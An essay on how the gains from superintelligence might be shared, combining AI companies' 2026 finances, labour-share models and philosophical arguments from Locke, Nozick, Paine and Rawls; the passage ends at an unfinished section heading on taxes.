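# Who should benefit from superintelligence and fusion energy: promises to share the gains and the risk that few will hold them

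## What there is to share, and the routes by which it reaches people

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that outperforms humans at nearly all intellectual work. Fusion energy is the energy that light atomic nuclei release when they join, the process that heats the sun. Nobody can buy either one yet. Both could make the world much richer, and economists, philosophers, AI developers and governments disagree about who should receive the new wealth and how. Some trust growth and competition to spread it. Some want companies to make binding commitments to share their profits before they earn them, or want governments to tax or part-own the companies. Others care most about getting the gains across borders, or about stopping anyone from monopolising the technology.

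Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, reserves the term for systems that match people at every cognitive task. Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy as much as the industrial revolution did. That definition concerns effects, so AI could meet it without being superintelligent. Millions of cheap copies of a system that does office work as well as an average employee might be enough.

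In late 2026 the strongest AI models write software and do long research and office tasks with little supervision. No developer has yet shown a system that beats people at nearly all intellectual work, and people still do most paid work.

### Rent and the labour share

Economists use "rent" to mean income above what was needed to bring an asset or service into use. It usually comes from scarcity or market power. Suppose it costs a company $60 a month to run an AI model for a customer, including a normal return to its investors. If no rival offers anything as good, the company may charge $100, and $40 of that is rent. If a rival then offers an equally good model at $65, the first company has to match that price. Its rent drops to $5, and the customer keeps the other $35.

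The $60 also has to cover the cost of failures, so rent is hard to measure in a risky business. If ten firms each invest $1 billion in a new technology and only one succeeds, the winner must earn $10 billion before the investors in all ten, as a group, get their money back. Someone who looked only at the winner would mistake $9 billion of that for rent.

The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to the owners of capital such as machines, buildings and software. If an economy has an income of $100 and workers receive $60, the labour share is 60%. If automation then doubles the income to $200 and workers receive $80, their pay has risen by a third, the owners' income has tripled from $40 to $120, and the labour share has fallen to 40%. Wages can therefore rise while the labour share falls, so people can disagree about whether workers in the same economy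 did well.

### Six routes

Gains from a technology can reach people through wages, profits and share values, taxes and public ownership, gifts, access to the technology itself, or lower prices.

Competition is enough to lower prices, even if companies have no wish to share their gains. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026 (Nolan, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). Customers kept that money, but many of them are businesses, and households benefit only if those businesses lower their own prices. People who buy little also save little, because the gain from lower prices is proportional to what they buy.

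Wages have mattered more than anything else for most families, and Korinek gives a compact account of why. Before the industrial revolution land was scarce, and populations grew until the typical income barely kept people alive. Industry then made it possible to multiply machines much faster than workers. Labour became the bottleneck, output in the advanced countries grew about 20-fold, and wages climbed with it. He writes the industrial economy as

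Y = A F(K, L)

where output Y depends on technology A, capital K and labour L. With AGI, and with robots to match, he writes

Y = A F(K, L + M)

where M stands for machines that can do a worker's job. The plus sign carries the argument, because it lets an employer swap a person for a machine at any time. If a machine does an hour of some task for $5, no employer has a reason to pay a person $20 for the same hour, and as people build more machines the ceiling comes down further. Korinek assumes this perfect substitution, and assumes capable robots as well, in order to see what would follow. The equation leaves open whether full automation will come.

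Short of that point, higher productivity may or may not raise pay. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) reviews studies in which AI made workers more productive. Noy and Zhang gave ChatGPT to some of 453 professionals doing writing tasks; it cut their time by 40% and raised the quality of their work by 18%. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed 5,172 customer-support agents, who resolved 15% more problems an hour with AI assistance, and novices improved most. But an employer with more productive staff can raise their pay, shorten their hours, take on more customers, or lay some of them off and keep the savings. Marciniak argues that the outcome depends on who owns the system, how much competition the employer faces and how well the workers can bargain. AI can also hurt people outside the firm. Hui, Reshef and Zhou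 found that freelancers in occupations exposed to text and image generators had less work and lower earnings after those tools came out, even if they had excellent records.

Profits and gains in share value go to owners, so someone with no savings gets nothing by this route. Founders, staff and early investors hold much of the stock in AI companies, but other savers can own some without choosing to, through index funds and American workplace pension accounts called 401(k) plans, as Revell noted in *Anthropic makes stock market debut* (2026).

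Governments can also take part of the gain and spend it or hand it out. They can tax profits, employees' pay or the sale of shares, or they can own shares, for example through a public wealth fund, which invests on the public's behalf and sends the returns to citizens or to the state budget. A profits tax generally raises nothing from a company while it makes losses, but a government that owns shares gains as soon as their price rises and loses when it falls.

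Pledged gifts are already large. Anthropic's seven cofounders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares in the company, according to *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee* (Fore, 2026). The company also matches its employees' donations, and that programme accounted for $2 billion of non-cash charges in the third quarter. Only the giver decides who receives a gift, so nobody else has a say in whether the money goes to a malaria charity or an AI research institute, though both may be worthy.

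Access means use of the technology itself, free or on terms that people can meet. A developer can release an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone may download and run, and a clinic that runs it may benefit without receiving any money from the developer. Marciniak thinks that such releases, smaller models and falling running costs let newcomers in, but that they still depend on advanced chips, big cloud providers and enough money to operate at scale. University research gives some idea of what happens to institutions with less access to such resources. Ahmed and Wahed, whose work he cites, analyzed 171,394 papers from 57 computer-science conferences and found that as deep learning spread, large technology firms and elite universities gained ground while mid- and lower-ranked universities lost it. They attribute this partly to unequal access to computing power.

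Some people also lose out, and their losses should be subtracted from the gains. Data centres used 22% of Ireland's electricity in 2024, up from 5% in 2015. In West London, where data centres had taken up much of the grid's spare capacity, some housing developers were told from 2022 that they might have to wait until 2037 for a connection.

### Share value is not profit

Much of today's AI wealth consists of share value, and a share price is an estimate of future profits. On 19 November 2026, Anthropic held the largest initial public offering (IPO), or first sale of shares to the public, on record. ABC News, in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), put the company's market value at the end of that day at roughly $1.75 trillion. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO*, put it at $1.27 trillion. The higher figure fits the share price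 better, because both reports valued the company at just over $2 trillion when the shares opened at $111.50, and the shares closed 13% lower.

Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, but its operating expenses were $17.5 billion. That left an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million the quarter before. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, mostly because of an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are debts that can turn into shares and so count as a larger liability when the shares rise in value. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) that revenue for the first nine months of the year was $33.2 billion and the net loss was $104 billion, $94 billion of it from a similar accounting adjustment. The company has also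 committed to spending $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is further from profit. The Information reported that its third-quarter revenue rose by nearly half to $10 billion (*OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*), while Landymore (2026) put its operating loss at more than $10.9 billion (*OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). The company plans to go public in 2027, according to Stan (2026) (*Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

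Shareholders have gained most visibly so far. Cameron reported that Anthropic employees' equity was worth over $270 billion at the first day's close. The company had about 5,300 employees at the end of September. Each of the founders holds more than $20 billion, and by one outside estimate some 600 early employees hold more than $100 million apiece. These shareholders can sell and spend the proceeds, though a rush to sell would push the price down. The share price already reflects expected profits, so adding Anthropic's $1.75 trillion value to the profits investors expect from it would count the same money twice.

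Shares can also lose their value while other gains remain. Marciniak's example is the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s. Listed American carriers raised their yearly capital spending from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, then cut it to $49 billion by 2002. WorldCom and Global Crossing failed and their shareholders did badly, but the fibre networks built in those years carried the later internet. He warns against relying too heavily on the comparison with AI, because AI chips lose their value much sooner than fibre.

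### Firms, classes and countries

People who argue about sharing the gains may mean a division among firms, classes or countries. The division among firms is between a model's developer, chip makers, data centre owners and the businesses that use the model. Anthropic blamed its third-quarter loss mainly on the high price of short-term computing, so part of what its customers paid went to its computing suppliers. The division among classes is between people who live from wages and people who live from capital, though an engineer with stock options belongs to both groups. The division among countries depends on where the owners live, which government can tax the companies, and who can get the technology.

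Making one of these more equal can leave the others unchanged. If a court split a giant AI company into ten competing firms, and someone who had owned 5% of the company received 5% of each firm, power among firms would be far more equal. But the same people would own everything, at least until competition reduced the profits. If the United States taxed its AI companies and divided the money equally among its residents, the gap between rich and poor Americans would narrow, but customers abroad, whose payments had helped fund the profits, would receive none of the money.

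Each person's share depends as much on how many people have a claim as on the total. Gains of $1 trillion a year, about fifteen times Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, would give each US resident about $2,900 if shared equally. Shared among the more than 8.2 billion people on Earth, they would give each person about $120, or 33 cents a day. The smaller payment could still do more good, since $120 adds 11% to the income of someone who lives on $3 a day, while $2,900 adds about 5% to an income of $60,000. Paying everyone on Earth $2,900 would take nearly $24 trillion a year, far more than the $1 trillion available.

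### Six questions to ask of a promise

Companies, founders and politicians have promised to share the gains from AI, in forms ranging from a sentence in a speech to a clause in a contract. We can compare these promises by asking who owes, to whom, how much, what triggers payment, who can change the terms, and who can sue. For example, an AI company might announce that it will give a tenth of its profits to humanity.

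It may not be obvious who owes the money, since a large company is usually a group of legal entities, and a promise from one does not automatically bind the others. A founder's personal pledge does not bind the company. A named fund has a bank account to receive the money and trustees who can ask where it is, while humanity as a whole has neither.

The amount to share depends on what "profits" means. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic made an operating loss and a much bigger net loss, but it reported an adjusted operating margin of 15%, which leaves out stock-based pay and the charges for matched donations. On $17 billion of revenue, that is an adjusted profit of about $2.5 billion. Sharing a tenth of profits would have meant around $250 million for the quarter by the adjusted measure and nothing by the other two.

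Payment under a promise to share gains might be due when profits pass a threshold, when a founder sells shares, or when someone declares that AGI has arrived. A trigger is weak if only the promisor can certify that it has been met. Who can change the promise later matters just as much. A board can generally withdraw a policy it adopted by its own vote, while changing a contract normally requires the other party's consent and repealing a statute requires a legislature.

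Standing is the legal right to bring a particular claim before a court. A promise made to everyone may not give anyone standing, or may give it only to a public official who has other duties. In that case the company can break the promise and harm only its reputation.

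## Who has a moral claim to the gains

A person with no legal claim to the gains may still have a moral claim to part of them, meaning that anyone who keeps everything wrongs that person. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a very broad claim of this kind in *Superintelligence* (2014). Under his "common good principle", people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. He thought a company could follow this principle and still reward its investors, for instance by committing in advance to give away part of any extremely large profits, an arrangement called a windfall clause.

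AI researchers and others who met at Asilomar, California, in 2017 included a similar idea among their 23 principles for AI. Their Shared Prosperity Principle is that the wealth AI creates should benefit all of humanity, and their Shared Benefit Principle is that "AI technologies should benefit and empower as many people as possible". *AI Should Provide a Shared Benefit for as Many People as Possible* (Conn, 2018) collects reactions to the second principle. Joshua Greene, a Harvard psychologist, took it as a message to whoever gets the technology first: "It's not yours." Patrick Lin, a philosopher, worried that a principle about benefiting as many people as possible might excuse serious harm to a few. The principle also doesn't specify how large the benefit should be, so a company that gave everyone on Earth one dollar would have benefited as many people as possible.

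These principles give no reasons why the gains should be shared. Some research also assumes that they should be. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (Nayebi, 2025), for example, starts from the assumption that the public should get a broad share and works out what it would take to fund one. A founder who answers "I built it, so it's mine" does offer an argument, and people have made it for a long time.

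### The builders' claim

John Locke argued in *Second Treatise* (1689) that people own their bodies and labour, so someone who works on an unowned thing mixes their labour with it and comes to own it, at least where "enough, and as good" remains for others. In *Anarchy, State and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick combined a similar principle of acquisition with a principle of transfer. He held that people who acquired their holdings justly may voluntarily sell them or give them away, and that the recipients then own them just as fully.

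An AI company can use Robert Nozick's view to argue that its owners are entitled to its profits, however large, because its investors chose to risk their money, its engineers chose to take the jobs and its customers chose to pay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* explains that he thought anyone who seizes the fruits of a person's labour takes the time that went into them without that person's consent. The argument depends on the exchanges being voluntary. If a developer trained its model on books that it had no right to copy, their authors have a claim against it, but the general public does not.

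Locke held that nobody could rightly own more than they could use before it spoiled, so a man who let his venison rot had taken his neighbour's share. Money has since let the rich avoid this limit, because gold and company shares do not spoil.

The condition about leaving enough for others, known as the Lockean proviso, matters more. In Nozick's version, a person may take an unowned thing only if he compensates anyone made worse off by no longer being able to use it. The owner of the only water hole in a desert may not charge what he likes, even if the other water holes dried up through no fault of his. A medical researcher who makes a new drug from common chemicals may sell it only on his own terms, because everyone else can still get the chemicals. A developer of superintelligence resembles the researcher as far as its algorithms go, but it looks more like the owner of the water hole when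 it buys up something scarce that others need, such as the grid capacity that data centres took up in West London.

Most people who lose out from AI would get nothing under Nozick's proviso. He excluded losses through competition, so a translator whose fees collapse because a model does the work for pennies would have no claim. But in Korinek's model of full automation, machines could end up doing every job for less than a person can live on. If all land already had an owner, someone without savings could then neither earn a living nor grow their own food, and might be better off in a world without private property. The theory would then require compensation, but only up to the standard of living in that world, which Nozick thought very low. He did not believe that a free market would ever breach the proviso, which is more plausible in an economy where nearly everyone can sell their labour.

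He also applied this to patents, which deprive later inventors of something they would have found for themselves. He suggested that a patent should last about as long as independent discovery would have taken. If the runner-up in a race to build some AI system were nine months behind, the winner would get about nine months of exclusive rights, whereas patents today generally last 20 years. This would limit how long the winner could shut out its rivals, but would not require it to share what it earned in the meantime.

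### The common inheritance

Everyone who makes something relies on other people's work. Locke himself tried to list the people behind a loaf of bread, including those who felled the timber for the plough and dug the iron for it. He credited at least nine-tenths of the value of useful products to labour and the rest to nature.

Thomas Paine, in *Agrarian Justice*, written in the winter of 1795–96, gave more weight to what nature had supplied. He argued that the earth in its natural state belonged to everyone, and that a farmer creates the improvement to a field but not the ground beneath it. Since nobody can separate the two, the farmer may keep the field but owes the community a ground-rent. Paine proposed to collect it by taking a tenth of what people left at death, and more if the heirs were distant relatives. He estimated that England's property was worth £1.3 billion and passed to new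 owners about once in 30 years, so the levy would raise nearly £5.7 million a year. That would pay £15 to everyone who reached 21 and £10 a year to everyone over 50. Rich and poor would both qualify, because he considered the payment a right rather than charity.

Paine included other kinds of property in the plan for a different reason. He thought that a person alone on an island could never become rich, so people owe society part of whatever they accumulate beyond what their own hands produce. Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, estimated the size of this debt. Incomes in the richest countries exceed those in the poorest by far more than differences in effort could explain. He attributed the gap mainly to "social capital", above all stored knowledge and the skills of organising and governing, and judged that it produces about 90% of income in countries like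 the United States. He wrote that one could therefore argue for a flat income tax of 90% to return the money to its real owners. Even a 70% tax would have funded every American government programme and left about $8,000 a year for each inhabitant.

Alperovitz and Daly (2008) argue in *The Rich Are Hogging Our Common Inheritance* that knowledge is an unearned gift from the past and should benefit everyone much more broadly. Americans produce about 15 times as much per hour as they did in 1870 without working harder, mostly because of discoveries that other people made. In Dollars & Sense's *The Undeserving Rich*, they add that few inventors are indispensable. Elisha Gray and Antonio Meucci came up with the telephone at the same time as Alexander Graham Bell or earlier, and the internet began as an American defence project. Nozick would have let Gray and Meucci use their own inventions, but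 Alperovitz and Daly also want the proceeds to be shared.

The percentages can't support such a strong claim. Suppose an engineer earns $100,000 in California and could earn only $10,000 in a poor country. By Simon's method, society produced $90,000 of the salary. But if the engineer hadn't worked, none of that work would have been done, so by the same method the engineer produced all $100,000. The two contributions add up to $190,000 because each depends on the other, and arithmetic can't divide the product between them. Sternberg (2010), in *The Knowledge Inheritance Theory Of Distributive Justice*, criticizes Alperovitz and Daly for, among other things, being confused about causality and undervaluing what individuals think up for themselves.

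Knowledge also differs from land. Unlike a farmer who fences a field, a company that uses calculus does not keep anyone else from using it. Locke wrote that nobody could feel injured by another man taking a long drink if a whole river of the same water remained. The inheritance argument is strongest where a company keeps others from using something it did not make, for example when it holds a patent on a discovery from public research.

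The argument applies far beyond AI. Plumbers and landlords also depend on inherited knowledge for their income, which is why Simon wanted to tax all income and Paine wanted to tax all estates. A special claim on AI needs a further premise. One possible premise is that developers train their models on text that millions of living people wrote, so those people contributed more directly than the inventors of calculus did. That would support payments to writers, but most people have written very little of the training data. Another is that AI companies will earn unusually large rents. A government could take part of a rent without discouraging the work that produced it, provided that it could measure the rent correctly. But this would justify taxing rents on oil or city land just as much.

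Common ownership also does not determine how to collect the money. The philosopher Philippe Van Parijs, whose proposal for a universal basic income Simon was responding to, denied that dividends were the only legitimate source of such an income, so ordinary taxes could also fund it.

### Payment for risk

In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) give an argument specific to AI. They argue that the arrival of superintelligence may carry some risk of human extinction, and that everyone would bear this risk, including a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. Because it is unfair to impose a danger on others and keep all the gains, they conclude that the girl should get a share if things turn out well.

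Her share depends on the size of the risk. Suppose a project has a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone, and we value each life at $1 million. Each person then bears an expected loss of $1,000, which comes to $8.2 trillion for 8.2 billion people. Gains of $1 trillion a year would take more than eight years to cover that. The result depends heavily on the $1 million figure. Economists often infer the value of a life from what people will pay to avoid small dangers. Rich people can pay more, so that method would award an American far more than the girl in Azerbaijan. Valuing every life equally would give everyone, including billionaires, the same payment.

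Developers might not have to compensate people in cash for the risks of superintelligence. If superintelligence cured a girl of a disease that would otherwise have killed her, she could be much better off even if the company kept all its profits. Bostrom and colleagues also warn that charging innovators for the risks they impose, without crediting them for the benefits they spread, could discourage useful experiments.

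The argument may justify stopping the project instead of sharing its profits. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nozick allowed people, in part of his book, to infringe others' rights without consent if they paid due compensation, but required consent first where compensation is impossible, as when the victim dies. Drivers impose tiny risks of death on pedestrians, and few people think they need each pedestrian's permission. But someone who puts the risk of extinction at one in ten is unlikely to think that compensation makes it acceptable. The case for a share is therefore most persuasive when the risk is large enough to deserve compensation but still small enough to be worth taking.

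### Need, and agreement in advance

An extra $1,000 usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one. Economists often represent this with logarithmic utility, u = ln(income), under which every doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing. On that assumption, $1,000 is worth about 50 times as much to someone with $20,000 a year as to someone with $1,020,000. If we should do more good when we can, and transferring $1,000 from the richer person to the poorer one does more good, then we should make the transfer.

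The same assumption gives selfish people a reason to share, as long as they don't know who will win. Suppose ten people each have $20,000 a year, and one of them, chosen at random, will receive another $1 million a year from a new technology. Without sharing, each person's expected utility is

0.9 × ln(20,000) + 0.1 × ln(1,020,000) ≈ 10.297

which is also the utility of a certain income of about $29,600. The average income will be $120,000, but the gamble is worth only about a quarter of that to each of them.

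| Arrangement | Winner's income | Each other person's income | Certain income of equal worth | Chance of winning above which a person would refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | $1,020,000 | $20,000 | $29,600 | – |
| Winner gives up a tenth of the prize | $920,000 | $31,100 | $43,700 | 81% |
| Equal shares | $120,000 | $120,000 | $120,000 | 46% |

Someone who felt 80% sure of winning would still agree to give up a tenth of the prize. Sharing might make the prize smaller, because people work less hard for money they can't keep. But for someone with a one-in-ten chance of winning, equal shares would be better than the original gamble until the prize shrank from $1 million to about $96,000.

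Bostrom and colleagues recommend an insurance-like scheme because nobody is sure who will create advanced AI, or where. They acknowledge that some places are less likely than others, which is a problem for the scheme. A farmer in Malawi with no chance of owning a leading AI company would gladly join the pool but has nothing to put into it, so selfish people with a real chance of winning have no reason to let the farmer in. The philosopher John Rawls avoided this problem by imagining people behind a "veil of ignorance", who do not know their place in society and so must allow for being the farmer. Those people would include the farmer, but their agreement is hypothetical. The argument therefore depends on the moral judgement that we should ignore our own luck when we choose rules, which an admirer of Nozick can reject.

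### Enough for everyone, or equal shares

Suppose the poorest family's income rises from $1,000 to $50,000 while the richest family's rises from $1 million to $1 billion. People who care about sufficiency, or everyone having enough, should be delighted, but those who care about equality will point out that the richest family now earns 20,000 times as much as the poorest, up from 1,000 times.

Several defenders of private property have accepted a duty to provide people with enough. Pomona College's *Necessity* (2015), a set of historical extracts, includes a passage from Locke's *First Treatise* in which charity gives a person with no other means of subsistence "a title" to enough of another's plenty to escape extreme want. Scholars dispute whether this gives the poor a right or only gives the rich a duty. The Earl of Clarendon wrote in 1676 that a starving man could take enough meat for one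 meal, but not an ox to feed him for a month. Neither writer supports a claim to a larger share of an AI company's profits by someone who already has enough, and the Lockean proviso doesn't either once everyone is above the baseline.

The other arguments can justify more than a minimum. The common inheritance argument supports paying people a percentage of income or wealth, so that payments grow with the economy. Paine, however, did not care how affluent some people became if nobody was miserable as a result. The risk argument supports a payment that depends on the danger and is owed even to people who are already comfortable. The argument from logarithmic utility favours redistribution towards equality until the damage to incentives outweighs the good that further transfers would do.

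Economic growth could make a guaranteed minimum income very cheap. Bostrom and colleagues imagine guaranteeing everyone on Earth $40,000 a year. At 2017 levels of output, that would have cost two to four times what the world produced. If the world economy grew 50- to 75-fold, it would cost 5% of output. They argue that in such a world, whether the rich give anything at all matters much more than how much they give.

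This argument is convincing about money but less so about power. A family that receives $40,000 a year may depend entirely on people who can stop the payments. The same paper notes that most people would rather be certain of controlling their own life than take a one-in-ten chance of controlling ten lives, and it recommends spreading power widely enough for individuals to keep that control.

### Whether the duty stops at the border

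Rawls argued that inequalities within a society are just only if they benefit its worst-off members, but he refused to apply this rule to the whole world. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999) he held that a country's wealth depends mainly on its political culture and on choices for which its people are responsible. He thought richer countries must help societies that are too poor or disorganised to run decent institutions, but only until those societies can manage for themselves. He imagined two countries that start out equally rich. One industrialises and saves, while the other prefers a more leisurely life, and decades later the first is twice as wealthy. Rawls thought it would be wrong to tax the first to benefit the second.

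Charles Beitz had already argued the opposite in *Political Theory and International Relations* (1979). He held that countries do not deserve the oil or fertile land they happen to have, and that trade and investment tie them into a single system of cooperation, so Rawls's rule for a society should apply to the world. Thomas Pogge, in *World Poverty and Human Rights* (2002), relied on a less demanding premise, that we must not harm people. He argued that rich countries impose trade and property rules that foreseeably keep others poor. He proposed a levy on natural resources, worth about 1% of world income, to end severe poverty worldwide, which is a sufficiency target.

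Rawls's example fits AI badly, because a preference for leisure does not explain why Malawi has no leading AI company. Beitz's premise about cooperation fits better, since American developers depend on chips from Taiwan and sell to customers worldwide. But a follower of Rawls could reply that trading partners owe each other only fair terms, which is much less than equal shares.

Some of the claims apply across borders whichever philosopher is right. The risk of extinction threatens Azerbaijan as much as California, and the proviso protects anyone left worse off by what an owner takes. It is less clear how far the inheritance argument applies across borders. Scientific knowledge came from many countries, but particular taxpayers paid for particular research, so Americans may have a better claim than Kenyans to the proceeds of an American government laboratory. Simon left justice between nations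 aside, even though his 90% figure came from comparing them. He did observe that rich countries could help poor ones fairly cheaply by exporting knowledge instead of goods.

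## The case that growth and competition will spread the gains

People who trust markets can accept that everyone has some moral claim to the gains from AI and still see no need for a new scheme to meet it. They expect competition to pass most of the gains on to customers. They also expect growth to keep workers' earnings up, so that ordinary taxes can pay to help anyone who falls behind.

This approach does not depend on anyone's promise. A company that cuts its prices to match a rival's does not owe anyone the lower prices, and it may raise them again if the rival fails. Taxes do better on the six questions because the law specifies who owes what and when, only a legislature can change the terms, and the tax authority can sue. But the money goes to the government, so residents have no right to any particular sum and people abroad have no right to anything.

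### How much innovators keep

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist, estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) what share of the value of new technology goes to the firms that introduce it. A firm that finds a cheaper way to make something can cut its price by less than its costs have fallen and keep the difference. If firms usually kept a large share, profits would rise strongly whenever productivity did. Nordhaus compared profits and productivity for American businesses outside farming from 1948 to 2001, and concluded that innovators kept about 2.2% of the benefit.

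Nordhaus estimated that innovators kept only about 7% of the gains from their inventions at first, and that their extra profits then shrank by about 20% a year. At those rates, an invention that saved the world $100 a year would bring its maker $7 in the first year, $5.60 in the second and less than $1 in the tenth. The maker would never collect more than $35, while the savings would reach $2,000 after 20 years. Economists give distant gains less weight, which raises the maker's share a little. In *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (2005), Nordhaus extended the estimates to major industries and again found that innovators kept very little.

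Cafe Hayek's *What a Bargain!* (2004), a post on a free-market economics blog, describes society as paying innovators $2.20 for every $100 of benefit. It mentions Nordhaus's suggestion that innovators accept so little because they are too optimistic. If so, the public benefits partly from investors' mistakes, as it did with the fibre networks of the 1990s.

The 2.2% is an average over all productivity growth, including growth from public research and ideas that anyone could copy. A firm with a good patent may keep much more of its invention's value. Even 2.2% of a large enough benefit would make the owners of an AI company extremely rich. If half of Anthropic's $1.75 trillion market value reflects profits above a normal return, and the company keeps 2.2% of the benefit it creates, the whole benefit is worth about $40 trillion. That is a lot for one company, but it isn't absurd if AI adds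 several percent to world output every year for decades. The company's high market value is therefore weak evidence that it will keep an unusually large part of the gains.

### AI is getting cheaper

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises a study by the research group Epoch AI, which tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given AI score on five standard tests in mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did just as well for 0.04 cents a question. The full report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), found no such rapid fall in the price of electricity, computing, batteries or DNA sequencing.

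Estimates of how fast prices fall vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study in which prices fell 10- to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance, and another in which they fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test but only about threefold on a harder one.

Some of the decline in AI prices may not last. Nils Lehr pointed out in a comment on Roodman and Bye's article that investors have been covering AI companies' losses, so part of the low price is a subsidy. Prices based on test scores also exclude much of the cost of completing a job. A law firm that uses a model to draft contracts still has to pay lawyers to check them, and their fees are not falling at the same 13-fold annual rate.

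The cost of reaching a given level of AI performance falls by 66% a quarter at first, and about half as fast two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that developers can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competition and better technology bring the price down. Open-weight models also push prices down. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card are no more than a year behind the leading models. A developer that stopped improving its models would soon have to compete with open models that are almost free.

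The economist Alex Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, thinks open models threaten the leading developers less than this suggests, because the leaders' own models are also getting cheaper to run at any given level of performance. Customers benefit either way. But many keep moving to newer models, so their total spending can rise, as it has at Anthropic, even as last year's performance becomes very cheap.

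### A smaller share of a larger economy

Cheaper AI is little comfort to a translator who has lost all their work to it, so the case for markets also needs an account of earnings. Tabarrok gives one in Marginal Revolution's *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (2026). The total income of workers is the labour share multiplied by output. Let s₀ and Y₀ be the labour share and output that the economy would have had without AI, and s₁ and Y₁ what it has with AI. Workers as a group lose nothing if

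s₁ × Y₁ ≥ s₀ × Y₀

which is the same as

Y₁ / Y₀ ≥ s₀ / s₁

Suppose that without AI the labour share would be 60% and the economy would grow by 2% a year. If AI raises growth to 5%, output after ten years will be about 34% higher than it would have been, and the labour share can fall to about 45% before workers as a group are worse off. With growth of 10% it can fall to 28%.

Tabarrok applies this to several views of AI's future. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to replace relatively few tasks profitably. On a version of that view, growth is 2.1%, the labour share falls to 56.6%, and compensating workers for their losses would take a transfer of 2.7% of GDP. Tabarrok expects AI to create new work for people as well. With his figures of 4.1% growth and a 51.4% labour share, workers gain even without a transfer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects much more disruption,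 which Tabarrok represents with 10% growth and a 22.9% labour share. The necessary transfer is then 5.3% of GDP, which is surprisingly little given that workers have lost more than half of their share.

### Three scenarios for 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper for Anthropic's research institute, models the American economy up to 2030. The model divides the economy into tasks and gives each one to a worker or to capital, whichever is cheaper. AI can help a worker do a task or take it over. In the model, AI directly affects only cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), which employ 62% of workers. People who lose these jobs have to search for new ones and find it hard to change occupation. The model assumes that every market is competitive and leaves out rapid progress in robotics and any response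 by governments.

By 2030, AI performs 4% of the economy's tasks in the modest scenario, 12% in the substantial one and 30% in the extreme one. That 30% is nearly half of today's cognitive work. In the extreme scenario, AI also more than doubles productivity on the tasks it affects, takes over nine-tenths of them completely and creates no new tasks for people. The paper gives no likelihood for any of the scenarios. It also reports a survey of 10,980 American adults, whose median answers imply an economy close to the substantial scenario.

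| In 2030, compared with no AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Total labour income | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Total capital income | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |
| Wages in cognitive occupations | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages in all other occupations | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

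In *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie* (2026), Tabarrok uses the extreme scenario to illustrate his argument. In that scenario, output rises by 32.4% while the labour share falls from 60% to 45.2%. If the economy would have produced $100 without AI, workers would receive about $59.80 instead of $60. In the paper's own total, however, wages are 0.5% higher than without AI.

Workers as a group are therefore no better or worse off than they would have been anyway, and the owners of capital receive almost all of the gain. That outcome is compatible with Nozick's view, but not with the belief that the public is owed part of the gain.

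The result depends heavily on how quickly people can build more capital. If AI makes data centres more profitable, investors build more of them until the return falls back to normal. In standard economic models, the whole productivity gain then goes to wages, which is a powerful argument for leaving markets alone. But the adjustment may take decades. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock grows by 3% for every 1% rise in the price of renting capital. If it grew by only 1%, labour's share in the extreme scenario would be 41.2% and output would be only 21.3% higher, so workers would receive about $50 instead of $60. If investors supplied unlimited capital at the old price, workers would receive about $70.

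Workers could also lose badly from AI that is good enough to replace them but not good enough to make the economy much richer. One modelled variant combined the capabilities of the substantial scenario with the heavy automation of the extreme one and a slow supply of capital. Output was 7.2% higher than without AI, but labour income fell by the equivalent of 4.3% of GDP. Restoring the income of cognitive workers would have used up 84% of the economy's gain. Tabarrok agrees that redistribution becomes very difficult when the labour share falls sharply and growth stays ordinary.

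### What existing taxes would bring in

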